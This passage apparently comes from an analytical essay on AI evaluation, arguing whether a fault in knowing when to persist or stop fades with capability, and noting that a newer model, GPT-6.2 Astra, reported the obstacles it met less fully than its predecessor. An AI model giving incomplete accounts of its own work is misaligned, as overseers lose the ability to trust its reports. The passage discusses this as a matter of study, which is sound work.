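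This is a reasonable way to use the word, but OpenAI still had to test task completion and conduct separately to discover the problem. The defender could argue more strongly by predicting that the fault occurs only at an intermediate stage, and that a more capable model will learn both when to persist and when to stop. GPT-6.2 Astra is only limited evidence for this prediction, because it was more capable than GPT-6 Astra but reported the obstacles it met less fully.
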